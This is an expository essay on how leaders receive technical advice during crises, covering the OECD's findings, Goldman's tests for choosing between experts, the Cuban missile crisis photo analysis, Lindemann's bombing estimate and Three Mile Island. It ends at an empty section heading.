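# How heads of government get technical advice during fast-moving technological crises

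## What a leader needs to know, and who can supply it

Technical advice in a crisis is what specialists tell a president or prime minister when a reactor, a virus, a weapon or a piece of software threatens harm and the government has to act before anyone fully understands the danger. The leader has the authority to evacuate a town or close an airspace, but the people who read the instruments, run the models or operate the machine have the technical knowledge. An advisory channel is any route by which their judgment reaches the leader, whether an office with a legal mandate or just a telephone number.

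In 2018 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, published *Scientific Advice During Crises*, which compares how governments organise such advice. It draws on a survey of 18 countries and the European Union and on a workshop of fifty scientists, policymakers and crisis managers. It deals mainly with natural hazards and disease, and with cooperation across borders. The report suggests that many of its observations extend to other kinds of crisis, which is plausible but which it did not test.

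### From measurement to decision

Getting from an event to a leader's decision takes five steps. People measure what is happening, interpret the measurements, combine the interpretations, and brief the leader, who then decides. The steps overlap in practice, and each decision raises new questions that require more measurement. Considering the steps separately is still useful because advice goes wrong in different ways at each one.

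Measuring means collecting the raw facts, such as a radiation reading or a count of hospital admissions. Instruments can fail, and people who hold data may withhold it. The OECD found that commercial interests, data protection law and national security limit sharing, and that some governments hesitate to admit that a crisis exists because they fear economic damage. During the Zika epidemic, Brazilian law limited the sharing of clinical data and samples with other countries. Participants in the workshop behind the OECD's *Scientific advice in crises* (2022) concluded that systems for collecting and analysing data in time had proved inadequate during COVID-19.

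A leader can learn little from a measurement until a specialist explains what it implies. When an Icelandic volcano sent ash across Europe in 2010, governments could not tell from a map of the ash whether aircraft could safely fly through it. They needed data from the engine manufacturers. Mistakes of interpretation can be hard to catch. Countries often have no formal procedure for checking scientific advice in a crisis, and they told the OECD that they relied on trusted sources, academic peer review and consensus. Tropical storm forecasters do better because agencies in different countries run different models and compare the results before they advise anyone. However, the models all use the same data, so forecasters can detect a faulty model this way but not a faulty sensor.

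Someone then has to combine the advice, since no specialty covers a whole crisis. In the pandemic, many countries added advisory groups as the damage spread from hospitals to schools and jobs. The social and economic groups often started late and had less visibility than the medical ones, according to the OECD's 2022 workshop, and governments had not tested beforehand how they would combine the different groups' advice. Combining advice can also hide disagreement from the leader, for example when three teams' different estimates are reduced to a single number.

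All of this has to fit into the minutes a leader can spare, so briefers reduce a range to a single figure or change "we have not looked" to "there is no evidence". The briefer may also be several steps removed from the people who took the measurements, and unable to answer the obvious follow-up question.

Finally, the leader weighs the advice against politics, diplomacy, money and logistics, so two leaders with identical evidence can reasonably decide differently. Margaret Thatcher, then British prime minister, said in 1989 that "advisers advise and ministers decide". When the journal Nature (2024) surveyed 295 specialists in science advice, 49% agreed with that view and 35% disagreed. Either side can blur the two roles, advisers by presenting their preferences as findings and politicians by claiming that the science required their choices.

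### The suppliers

The operator is the organisation that runs the technology in trouble, such as a power company or an AI developer. It has the most direct access to the measurements, along with the logs and the staff who know the system's quirks. It also has the most to lose from bad news. The regulator is the public body that licenses and inspects the operator. It employs engineers and has legal powers, but in an accident it may see only what the operator sends. An intelligence analyst works for the state and uses evidence such as aerial photographs or intercepted messages to learn what others would prefer to hide.

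An expert committee brings specialists together to agree on an assessment. Britain convenes one, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), for each crisis. A chief scientific adviser is an official who gathers scientific advice and presents it to the head of government. Harold Wilson appointed Britain's first, Solly Zuckerman, in 1964. Nature reports a legend that when a scientific problem came up in Downing Street, someone would shout down the hall for Zuckerman, who would arrive, give an opinion and leave no trace of his visit. At least half of the world's countries have no chief adviser with a staff, according to Soledad Quiroz of the Central University of Chile. The last source of advice is the personal confidant, whose influence rests on the leader's trust, whatever post they hold. A confidant may be a superb scientist or an old friend with little scientific expertise.

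Any of these people can fall into advisor capture, where an advisor's judgment serves the industry, institute or faction they depend on. For example, a leader might ask an engineer from the institute that designed a reactor whether the design caused the accident. The engineer may answer sincerely and still be biased, because their career's work and their department's budget depend on the answer.

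A back-channel is an informal route that bypasses the official one, such as a private call, a message group or a personal contact. Mobolaji Odubanjo, who runs the Nigerian Academy of Science, described the habit to Nature from the policymaker's side: "I call my friend who I trust to ask him what to do." The OECD found that informal networks can matter a great deal early in a crisis, or when formal structures prove inadequate. But people outside the conversation cannot easily assess how reliable the advice is.

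### Six crises

The suppliers look different when a clock is running. These are the main cases in the sections that follow.

| Crisis | Date | Decision the leader faced | Time available | Main source of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis | October 1962 | How to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba | Six days from first briefing to public announcement | Intelligence analysts reading aerial photographs |
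| Three Mile Island | March 1979 | Whether a damaged reactor called for a wide evacuation | Days | One senior official of the US nuclear regulator |
| Chernobyl | April 1986 | How to contain the reactor, and whom to evacuate | Hours to days | Scientists from the institutes behind the reactor |
| Fukushima | March 2011 | How far to evacuate, and whether workers could leave the plant | Hours to days | The operator and its regulator |
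| COVID-19 in Britain | Early 2020 | When to restrict daily life | Weeks | SAGE |
| AI model shutdown | June 2026 | Whether to restrict two new AI models | About a day | An outside company's test results, relayed by phone |

In the last case, the US government imposed export controls on the newest models from Anthropic, an AI developer. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traced the order to a call Amazon's chief executive made to the Treasury secretary the day before. At Chernobyl and Fukushima, the people who knew most about the reactors also stood to lose from what they reported.

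### Choosing between experts

If one adviser tells the leader that a reactor vessel will hold and another says it will fail, the leader cannot check the physics and has to judge which adviser to believe. That judgment seems to require the expertise the leader lacks.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice can have good reason to choose one expert over a rival without becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Goldman had courtrooms and public debates in mind, where there is usually some time, but having only hours to decide changes which of the five a leader can use.

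Experts' arguments give a leader only weak evidence about whom to trust. Most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can check them. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, which Goldman counts as a modest sign of superior knowledge. Speed and polish count for much less, since a practised debater has both. A leader can run this test in half an hour with two advisers in the same room. The objection that it takes some expertise to tell a real rebuttal from a fluent evasion seems largely right for highly technical disputes.

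Agreement is the evidence that leaders are most likely to overrate. Goldman's argument here is mathematical. Let H be the claim that the vessel will fail, X the event that the first expert believes H, and Y the event that the second does too. Hearing both experts should multiply the leader's odds on H by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

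The second fraction measures how much the second expert's opinion adds to the first's. Suppose the first expert would believe H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The first fraction is then 4, and a leader who began at even odds moves to 80%. A second expert who is equally reliable and works independently contributes another factor of 4, which takes the leader to about 94%. But if the second expert goes along with the first nine times in ten whether H is true or false, the second fraction is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1, and the leader stays at 80%, even after hearing from ten more such experts.

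Goldman describes two ways in which a second expert's agreement can add weight to a conclusion. The second expert may have reached it by a separate path, such as another experiment, or may have listened to the first expert's reasons and seriously tried to refute them. A second opinion is valuable because it comes from people who do not depend on the first adviser's data, employer or reasoning. In the first hours of a technological crisis, every expert may be working from one set of readings supplied by one company, so their agreement may give a leader little more evidence than a single expert's opinion would.

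The main advantage of credentials is that they take only minutes to check. They help a leader exclude impostors, but they are little help in choosing between two rival experts who both hold chairs at good universities. In a new kind of crisis, the relevant credential may not exist yet.

Of the ways to judge an expert, checking their interests holds up best in a crisis. Goldman notes that an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out, and a leader can ask "who pays you, and what happens to them if you are wrong?" in the middle of a meeting. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors. That gap is large enough to justify asking, though it does not prove that sponsors influenced anyone's judgment, since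 companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs. Asking does not help when a whole field shares a bias, or when everyone who understands the technology has worked for its maker.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence, and a novice can use them because esoteric claims can become checkable. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone can see whether it happened. The record is hard to get, though. Goldman's juror cannot leave the courtroom to research the witnesses, and a president with ninety minutes can't research the advisers either. In a crisis that lasts for days, advisers can predict in the morning what the instruments will show by evening, and a few such predictions can partly substitute for a longer record.

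A leader with only hours can ask advisers about their interests, look briefly at their credentials and make them argue in person. Independent agreement and a track record are better evidence, but they are available only if someone arranged for them before the crisis began.

### What practitioners report

People who give scientific advice for a living are mostly unhappy with how governments take it. Nature sent a survey to about 6,000 people, most of them on the mailing list of an international network for science advice, and almost 400 answered. Eighty per cent rated their own country's system as poor or patchy, and 78% said science advisers lack influence in government. Eighty per cent also thought policymakers do not understand science well enough, and 73% thought researchers do not understand how policy works. Because fewer than one in ten replied, and many of those work in science advice,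 the figures are better evidence of advisers' dissatisfaction than of how well the systems perform. Answers about COVID-19 were more mixed. Nearly 60% said their country had successfully brought science into its pandemic policy, but a quarter of that group also called failures of science advice a major contributor to excess deaths.

Practitioners also disagree about structure. The OECD contrasts centralised systems such as Britain's with distributed ones such as those of the United States and Germany. A centralised system responds faster and gives the leader one clear point of contact, but it is a single point of failure, and its advisers check their own work. In a distributed system, several agencies examine the same evidence and catch one another's errors, but there is some confusion about who gives the official scientific advice. Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences,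 told Nature that during the pandemic "no one knew who was in charge" of advice on public health. Most countries combine the two systems. The centralised model looks more attractive for a leader who has only hours to decide, provided that someone outside it can still give the leader a second opinion.

The complaint most relevant to emergencies is that advice arrives too slowly. Reports from the US National Academies typically took 18 months, though the academies produced some in a few weeks during the pandemic. In Finland, after a school shooting in April 2024, a team produced a synthesis of research on bullying and violence within a week, and the government has kept asking for more. Even a week is too long for a leader who must decide the same day. The OECD recommends setting up the advisory mechanism before a crisis, funding its upkeep, and holding regular joint drills for scientists and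 crisis managers so that they already know and trust one another.

This is sensible, but the evidence for it is largely what officials and advisers say about their own systems, which governments rarely evaluate. Peter Gluckman, a former chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister, pointed out to Nature that evaluation is hard because good advice behind the scenes commonly ends with a leader quietly dropping an idea.

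## Independent analysts who read the raw evidence: the Cuban missile crisis

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. American intelligence officers found them in mid-October, while Soviet crews were still setting them up. President John F. Kennedy then had six days to choose a response in secret with a group of advisers called ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. Hardly any of them could recognise a missile in a photograph taken from 70,000 feet, so they relied on government analysts who had examined the film themselves and had no stake in the missiles.

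The analysts served Kennedy well on questions they could answer from the film, such as what kind of missile was in Cuba. They did much worse on Soviet intentions and anything else the film did not show.

### From film to missile type

On the morning of Sunday 14 October, Major Richard Heyser flew a high-altitude U-2 spy plane over western Cuba. In six minutes he took 928 photographs covering a strip 75 miles wide, as the CIA officer Sherman Kent (1972) recounts in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*. The film reached the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), which analysed aerial film for the government, the next morning. Shortly before four that afternoon, an interpreter on a team of four announced that there were medium-range ballistic missiles in Cuba, according to Holland (2005) in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*.

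What the team could actually see was a set of long objects under canvas, lying on trailers near launching equipment. The most useful fact about them was their length. NPIC's director, Arthur Lundahl, later explained the method in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Art Lundahl, 1986*. An analyst sets a crosshair on one end of the object, moves it to the other end, and puts the two readings through a calculation that converts distance on the film into distance on the ground. The scale of the film is the focal length of the lens divided by the height of the aircraft. For a three-foot lens at 70,000 feet, that is

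$$\frac{3}{70{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{23{,}000}$$

At this scale an object 67 feet long takes up less than a millimetre of film. Lundahl's instruments measured to a thousandth of a millimetre, and he said repeated measurements agreed to within about half a foot.

To identify a missile from its length, the analysts needed a catalogue of Soviet missiles. American attachés had photographed missiles in Moscow parades, and other analysts had worked out ranges and payloads from the radio signals that missiles sent back during test flights. Two types were close to the right size: the SS-3, which was about 68 feet long and could fly 630 to 700 miles, and the SS-4, which was about 73 feet long and could fly 1,100 miles. The objects in Cuba measured 67 feet, which suggested an SS-3. But a nose cone adds four or five feet, so if the crews had not yet fitted the nose cones, the full length would be about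 72 feet, which suggested an SS-4. The analysts could not tell from the measurement alone whether the missiles could reach Washington.

Sidney Graybeal, who ran the CIA's missile and space division, identified the missile as the SS-4. He drew partly on Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the West and had passed on the operating manuals for these missiles. Graybeal knew from Penkovsky and other sources that crews normally fit the nose cone late, which pointed to the SS-4. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, he added that he thought the Soviets would not ship a missile that could hit only the southern states when they had one that could hit Washington. He was right about the missile, but this second reason was a guess about Soviet intentions, which he and most of his colleagues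 had misjudged a month earlier.

### Questions in the Cabinet Room

Kennedy heard the news from McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, at 8:45 on the morning of 16 October. Shortly before noon, Lundahl laid the photographs on the Cabinet Room table. Kennedy asked how he knew this was a medium-range missile, and Lundahl replied, "The length, sir." According to the History News Network, Kennedy then asked which part of the picture Lundahl meant, and Graybeal handed him photographs from the Moscow parades for comparison.

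Graybeal's answers to Kennedy's next questions, about time, are a good example of how to brief a leader on something uncertain. According to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962), he said the missiles were not ready to fire. When Kennedy asked how long they had and added, "We can't tell, I take it", Graybeal agreed that they couldn't. He explained that the crews had to check equipment that had just crossed an ocean and survey the launch positions precisely. If they had already done so, they could fire the one missile that stood at a launch point in two or three hours. This figure came largely from Penkovsky's manuals, which covered raising the missile, fuelling it and spinning up its gyroscopes. The analysts didn't know what state the equipment was in after the voyage, and no manual covered that. Graybeal later told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that a president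 needs to hear what analysts don't know as much as what they do.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was more confident. He argued that the missiles could not be ready, because the Soviets would never put nuclear warheads on a site without a fence. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, seems to have spotted the weakness in this argument, and asked whether the site might be operational except for the fence. McNamara's conclusion was probably correct, but his assumption about how the Soviets guarded warheads caused trouble later.

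Lundahl remembered the briefing as more conclusive than it was. In the 1986 interview, he recalled pointing out vans for nuclear warheads and telling Kennedy that he was "as sure of this as a photo interpreter can be sure of anything". On the tape, the analysts were sure about the missiles, but one whom the transcribers took to be Graybeal told Kennedy, "We can find nothing that would spell nuclear warhead". The recording is more reliable than Lundahl's memory 24 years later.

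The advisers met again at half past six that evening, without Lundahl or Graybeal. General Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, reported that the missiles had a range of 1,100 miles and could all be operational within two weeks, though one might be ready much sooner. Bundy pressed him on how anyone knew what a given Soviet missile could do. Carter mentioned test firings and accepted specifications. "But I don't know how we know," Bundy said, in the transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. Carter answered that he would have to bring in the analysts. He also told Kennedy that the missiles burned solid fuel, mainly because the photographs showed no radar and no equipment for handling liquid oxygen. Graybeal correctly described the missile, the SS-4, as liquid-fuelled, but it burned liquids that needed no liquid oxygen. Carter's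 mistake did no obvious harm, but nobody who had studied the evidence at first hand was there to correct it.

The evening meeting produced something close to a second opinion. McNamara said he had spent part of the day with his own experts trying to prove that the objects were not medium-range missiles, and had failed. He still called the exact range a guess. By Goldman's reasoning, a serious attempt to refute a conclusion adds real weight to it when the attempt fails. But McNamara's experts were working from the same photographs, so they could have caught an error of reasoning but not a deception in the field. A committee of missile specialists from several agencies also spent the afternoon studying the evidence. The National Security Council's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (1962) show that by the meeting of 20 October, a joint report by three expert bodies had replaced one team's reading.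 Participants spent the first twenty minutes hearing and discussing the report.

Kennedy's science adviser, the engineer Jerome Wiesner, seems to have played little part. The Miller Center's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis* doesn't list him as a participant on the morning or evening of 16 October, or on 18 October. Its *Executive Committee Meeting of the National Security Council* lists him on 23 October, the day after Kennedy told the public about the missiles. Attendance lists can't rule out private conversations, but it would make sense if Kennedy sought advice elsewhere, because identifying a Soviet missile took secret data and years of practice with it, and a general scientific adviser had less of both than Graybeal's division.

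### Why the date and the odds mattered

McNamara treated the analysts' estimate of when the missiles would be ready as a deadline for an air strike. According to the State Department's official record, which the John F. Kennedy Library reproduces, he told the morning meeting that the United States should bomb the missiles only before they became operational. After that, he could not promise that pilots would destroy them before the crews launched, and he expected a launch to cause chaos within 600 to 1,000 miles of Cuba. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, was not convinced. He argued that firing even one missile would mean general nuclear war, so Moscow would face a different kind of decision, whatever state the missiles were in. McNamara replied that nobody knew how well Moscow controlled its crews or the warheads. The date of readiness mattered much less if Rusk was right, and analysts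 could not settle the disagreement from the photographs.

Many of the advisers leaned towards bombing at first. Robert Kennedy recalled in *Thirteen Days* (1969) that an air strike had seemed "the only course". That evening the president asked what a strike on the missile sites alone would achieve, and Taylor warned him that the attackers could never be sure of hitting everything. The president then asked whether a larger attack, on aircraft as well as missiles, could be done in one day. Taylor expected the first strike to destroy most of the targets, but added, "We'll never get it all, Mr. President." The pilots would have to return daily for perhaps five days to finish the job. Before the president announced his decision, the Air Force also admitted that it could not guarantee to destroy every missile, and any that survived could carry a warhead big enough to destroy a city.

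Kennedy's advisers drew opposite conclusions from the same answer. The Joint Chiefs took it as a reason to attack aircraft and airfields as well as the missiles, and perhaps to invade afterwards. They said they would rather do nothing than bomb only the missiles. McNamara had estimated that an attack on that scale might kill two or three thousand Cubans. Those who wanted to avoid a war took the same uncertainty as a reason not to start with bombing, and McNamara outlined a blockade at the same meeting. Kennedy announced one on 22 October. He had other reasons too, including the danger to Berlin and to America's allies, so the technical answer did not decide the matter alone. But it did rule out a quick, clean strike, which had looked like the most attractive option that morning.

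### The September estimate and the man who disagreed

Less than a month before Heyser's flight, the American intelligence agencies had agreed, without dissent, that the Soviets were unlikely to base nuclear missiles in Cuba, although the Soviets were already doing so. Their reasoning is in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a formal estimate dated 19 September. They thought Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was arming it to deter an American invasion. They judged that putting nuclear forces there would be "incompatible with Soviet policy as we presently estimate it", since the Soviets had not put such missiles even in Eastern Europe. But they added that the possibility needed careful examination.

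The agencies had some excuse for their misjudgment. In *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, a review written for the agency's director in November, Lehman (1962) counted 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962, all of them false or misreadings of something else. The first missile equipment could not have reached the sites near San Cristóbal, west of Havana, before about 17 September, two days before the agencies approved the estimate, so no photograph could have corrected them. Lehman nevertheless called their judgment of Soviet risk-taking "gravely in error". They had assumed that Moscow was running an ordinary military aid programme, although the shipments were coming much faster than usual, Soviet troops were probably manning the new weapons, and Soviet crews had taken submarines on war patrols for Indonesia only a month before.

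John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected since August that the Soviets were putting offensive missiles in Cuba. Intelligence had revealed that they were installing SA-2s, anti-aircraft missiles able to shoot down a U-2, and McCone thought such an expensive network must be there to hide something. He raised the possibility with Kennedy in person on 22 and 23 August. He then left to get married, and in September he sent a series of cables from his honeymoon on the French Riviera. In one of them, *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20* (Office of the Historian), he suggested that the Soviets might take "an unexpected risk" to gain a bargaining position. In his *Memorandum for Discussion* of 17 October (McCone, 1962), he claimed to have predicted the missiles in at least a dozen reports.

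By most of Goldman's tests, Kennedy would have had reason to trust McCone less than the analysts who disagreed with him. McCone was new to intelligence and a strong anti-communist, and in August he had proposed faking an attack on the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. Every intelligence agency disagreed with him, as did, in Kent's later judgment, the four Soviet specialists whom Kennedy trusted most. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they were all reasoning from the same history of Soviet caution. But McCone had no direct evidence either, and in one cable he called his view a "hunch". He was also partly right for the wrong reason. Holland notes that the Soviet plan used the SA-2s to protect the missiles from air attack, not to blind the U-2. In September, Kennedy could have sent aircraft to look rather than choose between the two forecasts.

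### Six weeks without pictures

Instead, Kennedy's advisers cut back the U-2 flights over Cuba. On 30 August a U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory, and on 9 September another disappeared over China. The next day Bundy sent the officials who planned the missions three questions and gave them half an hour to reply. One was whether anyone involved in the planning might want to provoke an incident. It was reasonable to ask about advisers' interests, because the White House believed the CIA and the Pentagon had trapped Kennedy into the Bay of Pigs invasion, but the question put the planners on the defensive. At a meeting that evening, Rusk pressed for routes that kept away from the anti-aircraft sites. James Reber, one of the planners, later said that when men of that rank start drawing flight paths, "good intelligence officers just listen".

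As a result, four short missions, two of them outside Cuban airspace, replaced flights along the length of the island. Planners also cancelled any mission when forecasters expected more than 25% cloud cover. Lehman found that the four missions took 26 days to complete, and that the weather was bad on 20 of those days. When Heyser flew over San Cristóbal, nobody had photographed the area for 45 days.

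Meanwhile, people on the ground had seen the missiles. Graybeal went through about a thousand reports from refugees and agents and could explain most of them as sightings of smaller anti-aircraft missiles. Five worried him, including one of a trailer too long to turn a corner in a town. By about 3 October, CIA analysts had matched two convoy sightings and marked out the area around San Cristóbal for photography.

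No intelligence publication mentioned their suspicion. Since August, CIA managers had forbidden analysts to publish reports of missile bases until NPIC confirmed them from photographs. Kennedy had tightened the restriction on 1 September, when he told Carter that he wanted the news about anti-aircraft missiles "nailed right back into the box" until the White House chose to release it. The analysts therefore needed photographs, but no aircraft was going to photograph the place, and few of them had the security clearance to know that. According to Lehman, Kennedy might otherwise have heard about San Cristóbal just over a week earlier.

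Lehman was reviewing his own agency, and in a covering note he said he had tried "to write around the President's role". His memorandum records that Kennedy approved every flight his advisers requested. Holland, who had access to later releases, explains that the CIA had stopped requesting the riskier flights after officials made clear they would refuse them. By late September, relations between the CIA and the White House were so bad that CIA officers asked a colonel from another agency to submit the request for a flight over San Cristóbal, in case the White House dismissed it as CIA agitation. On 4 October, McCone argued against the restrictions. On 9 October, the senior officials agreed to recommend a single flight over western Cuba, after hearing that the odds of losing the aircraft were one in six. Kennedy approved it, but bad weather and pilot training delayed it until 14 October.

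Historians disagree about how much the delay mattered. Raymond Garthoff thought that finding the missiles a week or two earlier would not have changed Kennedy's situation. Holland asks what would have happened if the discovery had come a week to ten days later. By then analysts would have judged some of the missiles ready to launch, and Kennedy would have had little time to consider anything except an attack. Holland's question seems the better one, because more cloud could have postponed the flight that the interpreters' success depended on.

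### Weapons that nobody saw

After 16 October the U-2s flew without restriction, but the analysts still missed a great deal. On 20 October the CIA estimated that 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba. The true number was more than 40,000, writes Klein, a contributor to the History channel's website. The Soviets had dressed some soldiers as civilian farming advisers and kept many more below decks during the voyage, where aircraft could not photograph them.

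The most dangerous omission was the short-range nuclear weapons. Besides the missiles aimed at American cities, the Soviets had sent nuclear-armed cruise missiles and battlefield rockets. Norris (2012) explains in *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle* that the Americans did not know about these weapons, so the settlement of 28 October did not cover them. The World's *Cuban missile crisis take 2* (2016), reporting a BBC investigation, puts the number at about 100 and says they were still in Cuba in late November. The Joint Chiefs had planned for an invasion without knowing about them. If President Kennedy had taken the Chiefs' advice, American troops might have landed within range of nuclear weapons that no analyst had warned them about.

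Kennedy also asked repeatedly where the Soviets kept the warheads for the larger missiles, and never got a definite answer. On the first evening Carter had correctly named a guarded facility at Bejucal, south of Havana, as the best candidate, while stressing that the evidence was thin. But by the second week the interpreters had settled on a different site near the port of Mariel, about 20 miles away, according to the journalist Michael Dobbs in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*. They gave up on Bejucal because they could see no extra fencing or guard posts, according to declassified CIA documents described by the National Security Archive. McNamara had also assumed, on the first morning, that a warhead site would be fenced. The analysts had photographs of the bunkers but ruled them out because they expected Soviet officers to guard warheads in Cuba as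 they did at home.

### What Khrushchev's marshal told him

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also relied on technical advice, and it was wrong on a central question. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, inspected Cuba before the deployment and reported that his men could hide the missiles there, and Khrushchev believed him. This looks like advisor capture, because Biryuzov had strong reasons to find the plan workable. It was Khrushchev's own plan, and Biryuzov's service would carry it out. Soviet air defence officers might have given a better second opinion, since their forces had shot down a U-2 in 1960 and had good reason to study what its camera could see.

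The crews at the sites made the interpreters' work easier by following their usual routines. Carter told Kennedy that the launchers in Cuba stood four in a line, in groups about five miles apart, just as they did in the Soviet Union. Concealment worked better once the crews took it seriously. On 23 October, according to a transcript published by the University of Virginia Press, one of Kennedy's advisers reported extensive camouflage and said that three missiles at the most advanced site had disappeared. According to *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*, Lundahl told Kennedy that he did not know where the missiles were and that they might be "right back there in the trees". Pilots sent to bomb the site that morning would probably have missed them.

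## One trusted expert with direct access: Lindemann and Three Mile Island

Kennedy could question analysts from several agencies during the missile crisis, and his defence secretary had experts of his own. Other leaders have relied mainly on one trusted scientist. This adviser explains technical findings in plain language and decides which findings, and which disagreements among specialists, the leader hears about. A chief scientific adviser who speaks for a committee has less freedom, because the members know what they concluded. A lone adviser is quicker, but the leader may be unable to notice the adviser's mistakes.

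### Lindemann's estimate

Winston Churchill, Britain's prime minister for most of the Second World War, relied on his friend Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist. Churchill was so poor at mathematics that he twice failed the entrance examination for officer training, according to The Past's *Churchill and the scientists*. Lindemann ran a statistical section for him, and on 30 March 1942 sent him an estimate of what bombing could do to German cities.

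Lindemann started from German raids on British cities such as Birmingham and Hull, where a ton of bombs had made 100 to 200 people homeless on average. He expected each new British bomber to fly about 14 missions with three tons of bombs, so it would drop roughly 40 tons in its lifetime. Britain planned to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their bombs landed on built-up areas, the number of people they made homeless would be

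$$10{,}000 \times 40 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (100 \text{ to } 200) = 20 \text{ to } 40 \text{ million}$$

About 22 million Germans lived in the 58 largest towns. Lindemann concluded that bombing could drive most of them from their homes and that this would almost certainly break the people's spirit.

Henry Tizard, a senior scientist who had worked with the Air Ministry, disputed the inputs to Lindemann's estimate. He expected 7,000 bombers, and he doubted that more than a quarter of the bombs would land on target, partly because new navigation aids would not be ready before 1943. Those two corrections cut the result to about a third. Tizard thought the estimate was about five times too high. Wilkie writes in *Massacre by miscalculation* that the physicist Patrick Blackett, who worked for the navy, independently judged it six times too high. A survey of the damage after the war put the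 error at ten times.

Lindemann had good reason to doubt his own assumption about accuracy. The previous year, he had asked an assistant to compare photographs taken from British bombers with what the crews claimed to have hit. The assistant found that fewer than a third of the sorties had come within five miles of the target. When Tizard objected in writing, Lindemann replied that he had done the sums for the prime minister, not for statistical analysis, and that the effects would be catastrophic even if the numbers were off. His claim about morale was also doubtful. Nine days after his memorandum, the scientists studying Birmingham and Hull, including Solly Zuckerman, published their results, which showed anxiety but no mass anti-social behaviour.

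### Snow's warning and the historians' replies

The novelist and civil servant C. P. Snow made the quarrel famous in lectures at Harvard in 1960, which he published as *Science and Government*. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960) reported him as saying everyone knew that the bombing was not worth doing if Tizard and Blackett were right. In Snow's account, Lindemann won because he had Churchill's confidence. A review in The Washington Times (2013) quotes his recollection that people who complained to Churchill about Lindemann's influence "were shown the door".

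When critics objected to Snow's portrait of Lindemann, he replied that they had missed the point, because the position would be dangerous even if the wisest scientist in the world held it. "We must never tolerate a scientific overlord again," he wrote, in a passage quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*.

Several historians think Snow overstated Lindemann's influence or judged him too harshly. Langworth, in *Frederick Lindemann*, points out that Churchill had other scientific advisers, including Tizard and Zuckerman, whom Lindemann had brought to Churchill's attention. David Edgerton takes a favourable view of Lindemann as an adviser, according to a review published by the International Churchill Society (2013). The air force also received its order to bomb whole urban areas on 14 February 1942, six weeks before Lindemann's memorandum, which weakens Snow's case.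 Churchill had strategic reasons for bombing as well. A New Statesman review (2013) of Richard Overy's history of the bombing war notes that bombing let Churchill put off sending large armies to the continent and gave him something to show Stalin while there was no second front. The Cabinet asked a High Court judge to examine the competing arguments, and he doubted that Germany could withstand 12 to 18 months of intensified bombing if the Russians held out on land.

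These replies seriously weaken the claim that a bad estimate caused the bombing campaign, but they do less to undermine Snow's warning about Lindemann's position. Although Churchill had plenty of scientists, Wilkie notes that nobody else who could check the calculation had comparable political weight. Despite his standing, the judge lacked the expertise to check it. Still, much of the story comes from the losing side. Snow openly preferred Tizard, and Blackett, who helped shape the later accounts, had been one of the disputants.

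### Conflicting reports from Three Mile Island

President Jimmy Carter also came to depend on a single expert, but he chose his in the middle of a crisis. At 4 a.m. on Wednesday 28 March 1979, pumps failed at a nuclear power plant on Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Faulty equipment and mistakes by the control room staff then allowed the reactor to lose so much cooling water that part of its uranium core was exposed and overheated. That October, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, blamed human, institutional and mechanical failures.

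*Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) gives the fullest account of the advice that officials received. Walker was the historian of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which sponsored the book but placed no restrictions on it, and he often criticizes the agency.

The operator, Metropolitan Edison, lost the state government's trust on the first day by playing down the danger. Its vice president, Jack Herbein, told reporters on Thursday that at most 1% of the fuel was damaged. The NRC's reports were little better. On Wednesday morning a senior official at its emergency centre near Washington wrongly said the situation was under control. That night two NRC inspectors announced in Harrisburg, the state capital, that there had been no significant core damage, although their headquarters suspected otherwise. The emergency centre had no dedicated line to the plant and no speakerphone. When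 a call came in, staff laid the receiver on a chair and gathered round to listen.

Victor Stello, one of the NRC's leading reactor experts, worked out on Wednesday afternoon that the core was probably uncovered. The pipes were so hot that the vessel had to contain superheated steam, which could hardly form if water covered the fuel. He phoned the plant and urged the staff to add water, but failed to persuade them. Stello knew his information was incomplete, and he deferred to the staff there, who presumably knew more.

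### The reading above the stack

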